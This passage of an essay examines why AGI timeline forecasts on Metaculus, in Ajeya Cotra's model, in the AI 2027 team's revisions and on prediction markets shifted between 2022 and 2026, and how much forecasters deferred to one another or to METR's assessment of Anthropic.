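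Alexander's other explanation was that forecasters had become alarmed. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Yudkowsky had announced at the start of April that he expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. Alexander found almost nothing new about timelines in the post, but its tone had frightened people, including him, and he worried about an information cascade. He knew of one earlier case in which LessWrong had influenced Metaculus forecasts, when a debate there between Yudkowsky and Christiano about how suddenly AI would become powerful shifted a related question by only a few percentage points.

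The papers and the post all came out within about two weeks, so timing can't separate their effects. It does help rule out the biological anchors report as the cause. Alexander reviewed the report for his large readership in February, repeating its median of 2052, and within two months the crowd was moving quickly away from that date.

The response to the Chinchilla paper is further evidence that forecasters weren't using Cotra's model. Her model sets the size of an AI system by comparison with the brain, then calculates how much data the system needs. She had assumed that the data needed grows with the 0.8 power of size, so a system a thousand times larger would need about 250 times as much. Chinchilla implied that it would need a thousand times as much. In comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she explained that within her framework this makes training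 more expensive, which on its own would make the date later, but most people took the paper as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Newcomers and revised minds

In a comment on Leong's post, the economist Basil Halperin raised a problem with all these explanations. The median could have fallen because existing forecasters changed their minds or because new people with earlier dates joined. He argued that the two are equally informative in a market with real money, but on a forecasting site, a fall caused by new people joining might be only a composition effect, meaning a change in who is taking part.

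One commenter found that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month. Another counted about 60 new forecasters in the previous few days and suspected that hype about the papers and the panic on LessWrong had brought them in, though he said their forecasts might still be thoughtful.

With an ordinary average, 70 newcomers couldn't have produced the fall alone. They made up a fifth of the 354 forecasters, so to bring an average of 2042 down to 2036 they would have needed an average date of about 2012. But the community prediction is a weighted median. Metaculus keeps each person's latest forecast, numbers them from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to

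e^√n

This formula favours recent forecasts strongly. With 354 forecasters, the newest 25 have half of the total weight. One new forecast has a weight of about 2.8%, ten times what it would have if all counted equally. If the 70 newcomers were also the 70 most recent forecasters, they had about 87% of the weight between them, and an average date of about 2035 would have been enough to produce the whole fall. (These figures treat the community prediction as a weighted average, which is simpler than a weighted median but gives the right idea.)

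The newcomers' real share was smaller, because some existing forecasters must have updated in the same weeks, which would have put them among the newest too. These updates create a second composition effect, even without newcomers. A forecaster who reads the Chinchilla paper and moves her date earlier gains weight, because her forecast is now among the most recent. One who reads it and keeps her date loses weight unless she "reaffirms" her forecast, which is Metaculus's term for submitting the same one again. In a month with exciting news, the community prediction therefore leans towards the people who moved their dates earlier in response.

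It is reasonable for the community prediction to be sensitive to recent forecasts, because Metaculus wants it to respond to large changes of opinion and many old forecasts are out of date. But when the community prediction falls by six years, the headline figure doesn't show whether every forecaster moved their date six years earlier or a few dozen people caused the change.

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while when a question opens, because the first forecasts might "ground" or bias later ones. The weak question had been open for more than two years, so people who joined in April 2022 saw the crowd's date unless they had chosen to hide it. Metaculus also encourages forecasters to explain their reasoning in the comments, and according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they learn from each other this way.

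One of the site's two main scores compares a forecaster with an impartial baseline, so anyone who copies a good community prediction scores well. The other compares forecasters with each other, which gives them a reason to differ when they know something the crowd doesn't.

At the start of the month, seeing the crowd's date would have pulled newcomers towards 2042 and slowed the fall. After a few days, it would have pulled them towards the new, earlier date. Social influence can prolong a fall after the news that started it has passed, but it can't easily start one.

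The best evidence that attention affected the forecast comes from the day after Alexander's article. A blogger at New Savanna checked the weak question at about 2 pm and found a forecast of November 2032. At 4:42 pm it was 14 June 2032, and by the next morning it was 6 February 2032. About three new forecasts of 2027 could have caused the five-month fall that afternoon. Alexander's readers had probably followed his link to the question. If so, writing about the fall helped to continue it.

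Attention is less likely to explain the whole episode. If frightened newcomers had overreacted, some of the fall should have reversed as they calmed down or as other people returned to the question. The forecast date moved about ten weeks later between 19 June and 3 July, but it was still in 2029, three years earlier than the earliest date forecast in April, and by December it was October 2027. More AI news arrived in those months, so the absence of a lasting reversal is only moderate evidence that the April forecasters were responding to something real.

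When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers that summer, after all three papers, their date for machines that can do every task had barely moved since 2016. They had access to the same results as the Metaculus crowd, but most of them weren't reading LessWrong. There was no survey in 2021, so their dates could also have risen and fallen in between, and many of them may have paid no attention to language models. Still, the papers don't seem to have been enough to convince people outside the forecasting community that AGI was much closer. The forecasters were probably reacting to real evidence, but in a way that depended on who they were and whom they read.

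### One forecaster and Gato

In a comment on Jotto999's post, David Johnston, a forecaster on the weak question, explained his own dates. His forecast was 2034 when the community's was 2042. In May 2022 DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could hold a conversation, caption images and play Atari games, and he moved his forecast to 2026.

Johnston changed his forecast because of the question's wording, which required one system to handle both words and games. He had doubted that anyone would bother to build such a system, so the date might come long after AI could do each separately. Gato combined the two, which removed the doubt. This was an independent update, and it shows that a change in a Metaculus date can be misleading, since Johnston moved his forecast eight years earlier without necessarily thinking that AI in general was eight years closer.

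He added that he tends "to defer somewhat to the community". This had made his forecast later. If he gave the community's date of 2042 a quarter of the weight, for example, his private date before Gato would have been about 2031 rather than 2034. When the community's date moved earlier, someone like him would move his own earlier because of both the news and other people's reactions to it, and he would find it hard to say how much each had contributed.

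Kokotajlo thought the crowd should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. That is a fair criticism of anyone who had doubted that such a system was possible. It doesn't apply to Johnston, who had doubted that anyone would want to build one, because the published components couldn't show whether anyone would. Kokotajlo also said that people unfamiliar with the research should defer to Metaculus instead of to him or Yudkowsky, although he thought his own AGI forecasts were better than a typical Metaculus user's.

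Yudkowsky wrote that he hadn't updated on the news, mocked Metaculus for moving in "excruciatingly predictable" directions, and wondered whether a forecast of its future forecast would be saner. Metaculus already had such a question, *As of July 1 2022 when will top forecasters expect the first AGI* (2020). It opened in July 2020, a month before the general AI question, so it presumably refers to the weak one. When it closed on 26 April 2022, the median answer was May 2035, with the middle half of the probability between May 2031 and October 2040. The question resolved as June 2030.

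The weak date was already close to January 2032 when that question closed, so its 81 forecasters, as a group, hadn't expected the date to keep falling. Some of them probably hadn't updated their forecasts. If the direction was as predictable as Yudkowsky claimed, these forecasters missed it even though they could have won points by predicting it.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the fitted lines

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Ten days later, Leong reported that Metaculus forecasts put weakly general AI a little over two years away and general AI about ten years away. The Decoder soon reported forecast dates of January 2026 for weakly general AI and October 2031 for general AI, compared with October 2042 and mid-2057 a year earlier. It said that recent advances, especially in language models, had probably caused the change.

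Most of that year's drop in the forecast dates came before GPT-4. The date for weakly general AI had already moved fifteen years closer by 9 December 2022, and it moved less than two more years by spring 2023. The date for general AI moved about eighteen years closer by October 2022, before ChatGPT, and about eight more years after that.

As a share of the time remaining, however, the later falls were about as large. The weak date went from nearly five years away in December 2022 to less than three in spring 2023, and the general date went from about 17 years away to between eight and nine. Each was a cut of roughly 40% to 50%, close to the halving that Alexander noticed in April 2022.

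No major timeline report came out between ChatGPT and GPT-4 that could explain this shift. Alarm about AI did grow, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders include Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But this time the AI researchers' date also moved a long way, so the shift probably owes much more to evidence available to both groups than the drop in April 2022 did.

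Some people objected that the forecasters should have seen GPT-4 coming, because GPT-3 had been around for three years. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post replied that only insiders had known what these models could do. To everyone else, the commenter said, excitement about AI had sounded like excitement about cryptocurrency scams, and they could tell the difference only by using the models. People in that position had new evidence when they changed their forecasts, although the technology was older.

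The same post led to a dispute about how quickly the predicted date for general AI was getting earlier. Gabe M, a commenter, fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the date had moved 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed. He first got 6.5 years, but the figure changed when he downloaded the data again. On that trend, the predicted date would reach the present on 9 October 2025.

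Gwern objected that a straight line missed the slow rise through 2021 and the steep fall that followed. When Gabe M used only the forecasts from 2022 onwards, the slope became 16 years per year and the meeting point moved to Halloween 2023. Another commenter, dsj, thought a single sharp drop in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat, noisy line fitted as well, which would leave no steady trend to extend. Both meeting points have passed, and in late October 2025 the median was June 2033.

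The timing of the turn matters more than the slope because it narrows down the possible causes. Gwern placed the turn around December 2021 and couldn't think of anything important that had happened then. If it had come in February 2022 or later, he could have pointed to Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato or DALL-E 2. Dsj replied that the data were too noisy to pick out a month, since some forecasts made in early 2022 gave later dates than some made in late 2021. He suggested chain-of-thought prompting as a possible cause. This technique, which improves language models' answers by having them write out intermediate steps, was starting to attract attention around then.

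The weak question gives gwern some support. Its date fell from 2047 in October 2021 to 2042 the following spring, so about five years of the fall came before the April papers. If the turn did come in December 2021, an argument could have contributed to it, because Yudkowsky published his long essay against the biological anchors report that month. Though the essay contained little new evidence about AI, forecasters who had leaned on Cotra's date might have stopped doing so after reading it. Such a correction would show how much weight the report had been getting, but the forecasts are too noisy to date the turn or to attribute it to the essay.

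In the comments on that post, Christopher King pointed out that a third Metaculus question put superintelligence 42.6 months after weakly general AI, while general AI was then forecast about eight years after weakly general AI. Together, these forecasts put superintelligence before general AI, which shouldn't happen. Another commenter attributed this to different criteria, and King replied that the criteria still required the longer gap. Small mismatches are normal because medians don't subtract exactly and different people answered each question. This one is large enough to suggest that the crowd wasn't working from a single published scenario, since someone copying a scenario would get the events in order.

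### Cotra's revision of August 2022

Cotra shortened her own timeline between the two big falls. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change on the EA Forum on 3 August, in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Cotra's new probabilities of transformative AI were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Two years earlier, she had given about 15% by 2036. One reader asked for the title to mention her estimate of roughly 15% by 2030, so that people would not think they were safe until 2040.

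By the time of Cotra's announcement, the weak question's date had already fallen from 2042 to early 2029, so her announcement can't have caused the fall in April or the one in May and June. If crowds took their dates from Cotra, the date should have fallen after her announcement.

Cotra didn't necessarily take her date from the crowd. She said her post listed fairly gradual changes in her view over two years, and that she was writing it because people had asked, not because her view had suddenly changed. Her view may have started to change before the Metaculus forecast did. She and other people could also have heard each other's views in conversation long before August. She credited Christiano, Kokotajlo and the researcher Carl Shulman with help on her most important reasons.

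She listed those reasons roughly in order of importance. First, she had been picturing an AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, since this would quickly lead to the rest. Second, she doubted that the first such systems would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which reduced her estimate of the computation needed to train them. She also took seriously the idea that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough, and allowed for the possibility that growing investment and AI itself would speed up research.

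She listed these four before mentioning that deep learning had continued to improve without hitting a wall and that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. A last correction raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold. By her account, the news that Metaculus forecasters were reacting to that spring explained a fairly small part of her shift of ten or twelve years. The largest part came from changing what she was forecasting and rethinking known facts. The two medians moved in the same direction within months of each other, apparently for mostly different reasons.

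Cotra acknowledged that her stated reasons for revising her dates might not be the real ones. She thought she had an incentive to update too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier view look unreasonable. But most of her social group was emotionally committed to short timelines. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, although most people in the world, including economists and AI researchers, would have said they were too early. She guessed that the revision might have put her near the median of the people she spent most time with. The same pressure would have affected Metaculus forecasters in those circles, so her median and theirs could both have fallen without either following the other.

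Cotra's revision may have had some influence afterwards. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament cited it, and by October the crowd's date for general AI was 2039, almost the same as her 2040. But by the following spring the crowd's date had moved to 2031 although she had not revised hers again, so the crowd had not settled on her date.

In August, a commenter on Cotra's post had noticed that she, the staff of MIRI and the Metaculus forecasters gave very different arguments about timelines, but that the medians he heard from them were quite similar. He found all the arguments weak, and thought "it would be very easy for all of us to be wrong simultaneously." Agreement between people who reason differently is usually reassuring, because their mistakes should differ too, but it is less so if they all feel the same social pressure about which dates are reasonable. Cotra's account suggests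 that she, at least, felt that pressure.

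## Forecasts after AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

Cotra revised her forecast once in two years. The AI 2027 team published revisions on 31 December 2025 and on 2 April, 16 August and 10 November 2026, usually with detailed reasons, which makes it easier to check whether other forecasters followed them.

Metaculus has the best record of a crowd's forecasts in that time. The February 2025 date below and the two dates from between July and October 2026 come from Metaculus itself. Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026) recorded the pair of dates for February 2026, and Longterm Wiki saved copies of the general AI page later that month and in March.

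| Reading | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) | What the AI 2027 team had done since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | | April 2030 | |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Published *AI 2027* |
| February 2026 | February 2028 | July 2033 | Released a new model that gave later dates |
| 26 February 2026 | | April 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | |
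| Between July and October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Moved its dates earlier |
| Late 2026 | | April 2030 | Forecast superhuman AI researchers in 2027 |

### The crowd moves away from the report

AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025. Six weeks earlier, the Metaculus date for general AI lay between Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031. A forecaster who trusted the team's medians had little reason to move, and one who took 2027 from the title should have moved earlier. Instead the crowd's date went more than three years later, past both authors' medians. (80,000 Hours counts a move of two years to 2033, which implies a start in 2031, but the February page gave April 2030.)

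The passage of time alone could explain up to about half of the 38-month shift. In February 2025 the crowd gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by October 2026, 20 months away. If that chance was spread evenly, 10 percentage points of it fell in the eight months to late October 2025. The midpoint of the remaining 90% is the February forecast's 55% point. That forecast put its 50% point in April 2030 and its 75% point in April 2038, so its 55% point falls in late 2031 at the latest.

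Disappointment with progress in 2025 probably explains much of the rest. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 had not brought the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible. The post also said there was a reasonable case that the year's results made automation by 2033 more likely, since they increased confidence in the existing trend, but not by enough to outweigh the bad news. Forecasters who reasoned this way would shift probability from early dates to later ones without concluding that AI had stalled.

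AI 2027 may still have had a short-lived effect. There is no reading between February and October, and under Metaculus's weighting formula, with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 60 or so forecasts have half of the total weight. Anyone who read the scenario in April, entered 2027 and never updated their forecast would have had almost no weight by the autumn. A temporary dip in the spring could therefore have gone unrecorded, but a lasting shift towards 2027 should have shown up in October.

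Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) seem to have thought that people were misreading the title of *AI 2027*. On 22 November they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", repeating that 2027 was not their median.

### A revision with little new evidence

On 31 December 2025 the team released a new model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. The team defines full coding automation as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The team attributed more of the shift to changes in the modelling than to new evidence about AI.

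This makes the revision a good test for copying, because only people who relied on the old model had much reason to change their forecasts. A reader who had given that model a quarter of the weight should have moved their forecast 9 to 15 months later, and one who had given it half the weight, 18 to 30 months. Movement would not prove copying, since the new modelling might persuade readers who had not relied on the old. But if nobody moves, that is fairly strong evidence that few people were relying on the old model.

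Metaculus forecasts hardly moved. Between late October and February, the general AI date moved one month later and the weak AI date four months later, and the passage of time alone would have moved both somewhat. By 26 February the general AI date had moved three months earlier again. If forecasters had given the team's model half the weight, their dates would have looked quite different. A weight of 5% or 10% would be hard to detect, because it implies a move of only two to six months, and the general AI date can move that far in a few weeks for no obvious reason.

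News of faster AI progress could also have hidden a response to the revisions by pulling forecasts earlier. Early in 2026, METR released new measurements of AI time horizons. A time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online post about the release, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. From this it derived a median of three years to AGI, though it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. This left only a few weeks in which forecasts could have responded to the revisions without also responding to METR's release, and the Metaculus readings come from before and after those weeks.

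A reader's comment to the AI Futures Project shows another way the test can miss copying. The reader said they had revised their picture of the world after AI 2027, and called the team "a primary trusted source". They took the headline of the new model to be a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, so they had been treating the title as the forecast. But they did not simply adopt 2031. They said they trusted the team somewhat less after the change, and still expected several of the scenario's milestones by 2027.

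The calculation of deference assumes that people give a report the same weight after its date changes, but this reader gave it less. A crowd of such readers would have barely changed their forecasts on 31 December, even though many of them had originally taken their dates from AI 2027. The team's own members deferred more to the model. The same reader quoted one of them as saying that he had noticed a clash between the model and his intuitions, decided that his intuitions were probably wrong, and moved his timeline later.

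### The spring and summer of 2026

The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2 April 2026), instead brought forward Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team gave several reasons, most of them based on METR's work. It had switched to METR's new measurements and added new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought full coding automation would require, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

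A rough calculation shows how much of his shift came from each change. In April the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, reaching three years of work takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one year takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months at 4 months each. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 of the 24 months' difference, depending on which change is applied first. (The team's own model gives earlier dates than this because it lets progress speed up.) So most of the revision came from public measurements, and the rest from one person's impression of one system.

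The team also gave a little weight to the views of some AI company researchers it respects, who kept saying that automated AI research was close. It argued that if nobody at the companies expected automation by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in its favour.

Metaculus forecasters had begun to move their dates earlier before any of this appeared. Copies of the general AI page saved by Longterm Wiki show a date of April 2033 on 26 February and September 2032 on 15 March, more than two weeks before the April revision. Shared evidence is the most obvious explanation for both the forecasters' move and the revision. Two weeks after the revision, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, and attributed this to reasoning models,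 which work through a problem at length before answering.

The LEAP panel drew much more cautious conclusions from the same measurements in those weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Eight hours was only 2.4 doublings from the survey's starting point of 1.5 hours. At Kokotajlo's doubling time, AI would reach it in about February 2027, and even at METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, it would do so by September 2027. If the experts had been taking their expectations from the AI 2027 team, their median would not have been three years later than Kokotajlo's doubling time implies, on a question that depends so directly on the team's favourite benchmark.

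On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about double the figure from three weeks before. The surveyed experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours.

At the next Metaculus reading, some time between July and October, the date for general AI was November 2030. Measured from February, the crowd had cut the time remaining from a little over seven years to a little over four, or by just over 40%. Between January and August, Lifland's median for coding automation shrank by about the same proportion, and Kokotajlo's by about two thirds. A group following Kokotajlo would have moved further than the crowd did. A group following Lifland would have moved about as far, but so would a group that independently interpreted METR's measurements the way Lifland did.

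The spread of the crowd's forecast also narrowed. In February 2025 the middle half of its probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038, and in the later reading it ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Convergence on a published date would produce this narrowing, but so would other causes. The near end had to move because October 2026 was approaching without AGI, and faster progress is enough to explain the 18-month shift at the far end.

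### Borrowed numbers in the August update

In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as slightly shorter than before. Their medians for full coding automation were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland).

It is more useful as evidence of deference within the team. The team's simplest model uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift at full automation at 20. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

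Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.6 months, but he raised it to 5 because he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought doubling takes longer. At 3.6 months, the same calculation takes 15 months and gives late November 2027, so in this simple model his deference had a modest effect, making his short timeline about six months longer. Cases like this are rare because forecasters seldom publish both the number they would have used alone and the number they settled on.

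The forecasts are also hard to count as independent. Cotra had said by then that she deferred heavily to Greenblatt, and one of Kokotajlo's inputs now partly reflected Greenblatt's views as well.

Lifland and colleagues tried three ways of deciding how capable an AI must be to automate coding, using METR's time horizons, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign that the forecast was robust. It is only a weak sign, because the three methods feed the same larger model and the same people chose the inputs, so an error in the rest of the model would shift all three dates together.

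### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a finding that led many people to change their forecast dates within two weeks. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* looked at how fast Anthropic was improving its Claude models. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

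According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and showed a 1.9-fold increase in pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other defensible analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

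AP (2026) reported the finding the same day. Five days later, the AI 2027 team revised its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The team expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the group's earliest forecast, a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

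They named METR's report as the biggest single source of the change. From it, they estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's measurement). In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

Nearly all of the update's calculations give dates in 2027 or the first half of 2028. One extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the speed-ups that staff report and gives mid-2028. A third extends a graph of the share of Anthropic's research that AI already does and gives late 2027. The main model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November, gives February 2027. Much of this agreement depends on Anthropic, which supplied the graph, the staff reports and the data behind METR's estimate.

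Restricting the model to runs that match METR's figure also assumes that the figure is correct. A forecaster who gave a speed-up of 1.7 only a 4% chance should keep some doubt. Suppose METR would arrive at such an estimate 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her probability should then rise from 4% to about 27%, a large increase that still leaves METR more likely wrong than right. To reach 70%, she would have to believe that METR would arrive at such an estimate less than 2% of the time if it were false. The authors could fairly reply that the 4% came from a model, and that such a large surprise is a reason to distrust the model. They spend part of their update asking why it failed.

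### Who moved next

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) listed other people who had shortened their timelines by 18 November. Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. A day later, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, cutting the remaining time by more than half.

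Sentinel's revision became public two weeks after METR's report and nine days after the AI 2027 team's revision. Sentinel may have been responding to METR, to the team, or to both, or it may have been rethinking its forecast for months and found November a natural time to say so. The AI 2027 team's case is much clearer because the team stated its main reason and had published a forecast less than three months earlier.

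The Metaculus crowd reacted less strongly. In late 2026 its date for general AI was April 2030, seven months earlier than in a reading taken sometime between July and October, and part of that shift may have come in the weeks before METR's report. Forecasters almost certainly saw the AI 2027 team's update, because the question's page listed it. The question's wording may have kept their date later, because an AI that surpasses human researchers would not meet the criteria until a system could also assemble a complex model car, and forecasters may doubt that this would follow quickly. Even so, if the crowd had taken its date from the AI 2027 team, the date would not still have been in 2030.

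### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together.

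With most evidence about AI, a forecaster can do her own analysis instead of trusting someone else's. She can download benchmark scores and fit her own trend line, and if METR's time horizons look wrong to her, she can say which tasks are at fault. In this case she can use the published part of the analysis, but she can't interpret the hidden part herself and can only decide how far to trust METR. That is deference, however careful she is about it, and it may well be wise, since METR had weeks of access and she had none.

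Any error in METR's estimate of the speedup moves the dates of all the forecasters who use it in the same direction. Suppose several forecasters think that a superhuman AI researcher is three years of progress away at the old pace. At twice that pace, they all get May 2028. If the true speedup is 1.3 times, the date is early 2029, and if it is 3 times, the date is November 2027.

Public information might have revealed much of this earlier. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public one said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just under 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in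 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

Mowshowitz therefore thought that many of the November revisions were months overdue, and asked whether people had needed to hear it from METR's staff before believing what the companies were saying. One decent reason to give METR more weight is that an AI company gains from seeming to be ahead and METR does not, so the same claim is better evidence when it comes from METR. If that is why people revised their forecasts, they were responding to who made the claim as much as to the claim itself.

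Unlike most people that month, Karthik Tadepalli grew uncomfortable with his own conclusion after publishing an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR measured how far AI speeds up AI research, which doesn't show whether superhuman researchers would soon lead to AI that is superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines mostly dispute that later step, so the report gave them no reason to change their minds.

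Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR found that growth in the computation used for training models was not a large part of the explanation, but he points out that METR did not rule out growth in the computation used for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental computation relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computation for experiments. Anthropic knows how much it uses for this, but Tadepalli can only infer the amount from what would have been sensible.

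He also criticizes a set of informal polls in which Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to report how much AI speeds up their work, with answers reaching 12 times in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but both Tadepalli's explanation and one by Cotra had used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. He now calculates that if the speed-up were even 7 times, Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep frontier AI, the median answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He suspects that the form of the question affects the answers, because people who report being 12 times as productive would hesitate to say they were 1,100% more productive.

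At least two of the explanations that readers might have consulted to check METR's conclusion relied on the same polls. Both of Tadepalli's pieces also used Greenblatt's model.

Tadepalli partly reversed his view, as one would expect from someone who had first given a report too much weight. This is a single case, though, and new evidence played a part, since he also cites the strong results of Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models as a sign that secret internal AI systems matter less than he had thought. Mowshowitz, who had no such view to reverse, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people had gone too far, too fast, by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. Both had read the same assessment as the AI 2027 team, and both gave later dates.

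## Prediction markets and financial markets

Metaculus forecasters who take their dates from a report risk only their scores, while traders who do so can lose money to someone better informed. A contract on AGI before 2030 pays $1 if AGI arrives by then and nothing otherwise, so its price in cents is roughly the probability traders assign to it. If they had all read one report and pushed the price to 60 cents, someone whose own evidence pointed to a 40% probability could buy the other side for 40 cents and expect to collect 60 cents on average. Such purchases push the price back down, at the expense of the traders who copied the report.

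This discipline needs traders who find it worth their while to correct a price, and on AGI few do.

### Betting on AGI

The two largest real-money prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, both offer contracts on what OpenAI will announce. The Kalshi prices below come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing on a cryptocurrency app. The Polymarket price comes from The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets*, which gave one range for both sites. The last row shows a small play-money market, Manifold's *Will AI achieve AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) by 2030?*.

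| Market | It pays "Yes" if | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 (about April 2026) |
| Polymarket | OpenAI or its official representative announces AGI by the end of 2026 | 11–15% (late 2025) |
| Manifold | One system matches human experts in at least five fields, learns new tasks from little instruction, and meets further conditions | 50% before 2030 (May 2026) |

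Take someone who thinks Kalshi's 44% is too high. "No" costs her 56 cents, and she must wait until the end of 2029 for her dollar. If she puts the true chance at 38%, she expects 62 cents back, a return of about 2.8% a year. A safe bond paying 4% would do better. On the same assumption, nobody whose estimate lies between about 35% and 51% has a reason to trade, so a price borrowed from a report could sit there for years. (If the platform pays interest on the stake, the range is narrower.)

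Very little money is involved. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, showed $78,000 of total trading in the OpenAI contract in June 2026, by 504 traders, with about $9,100 available to trade against. The average transaction was about $23. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of that month had attracted $1.82 million. In a 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that long-horizon questions lose out to sports bets. He also noted that traders have coined a rude word for someone who correctly predicts an event but loses the bet on a technicality in the rules.

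An OpenAI announcement is an odd proxy for AGI, because the company might announce early for publicity or build AGI without announcing it. A trader who agrees with every date in AI 2027 might therefore still buy "No".

On Manifold, the person who creates a market chooses its rules and can change them later. The creator of *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* first asked whether employers would prefer the AI to a remote worker. On 9 April 2025 he switched to criteria from a DeepMind paper, but left open what level of performance to require. AI 2027 had come out six days earlier, so a change in the price that week could have come from the scenario or from the new definition.

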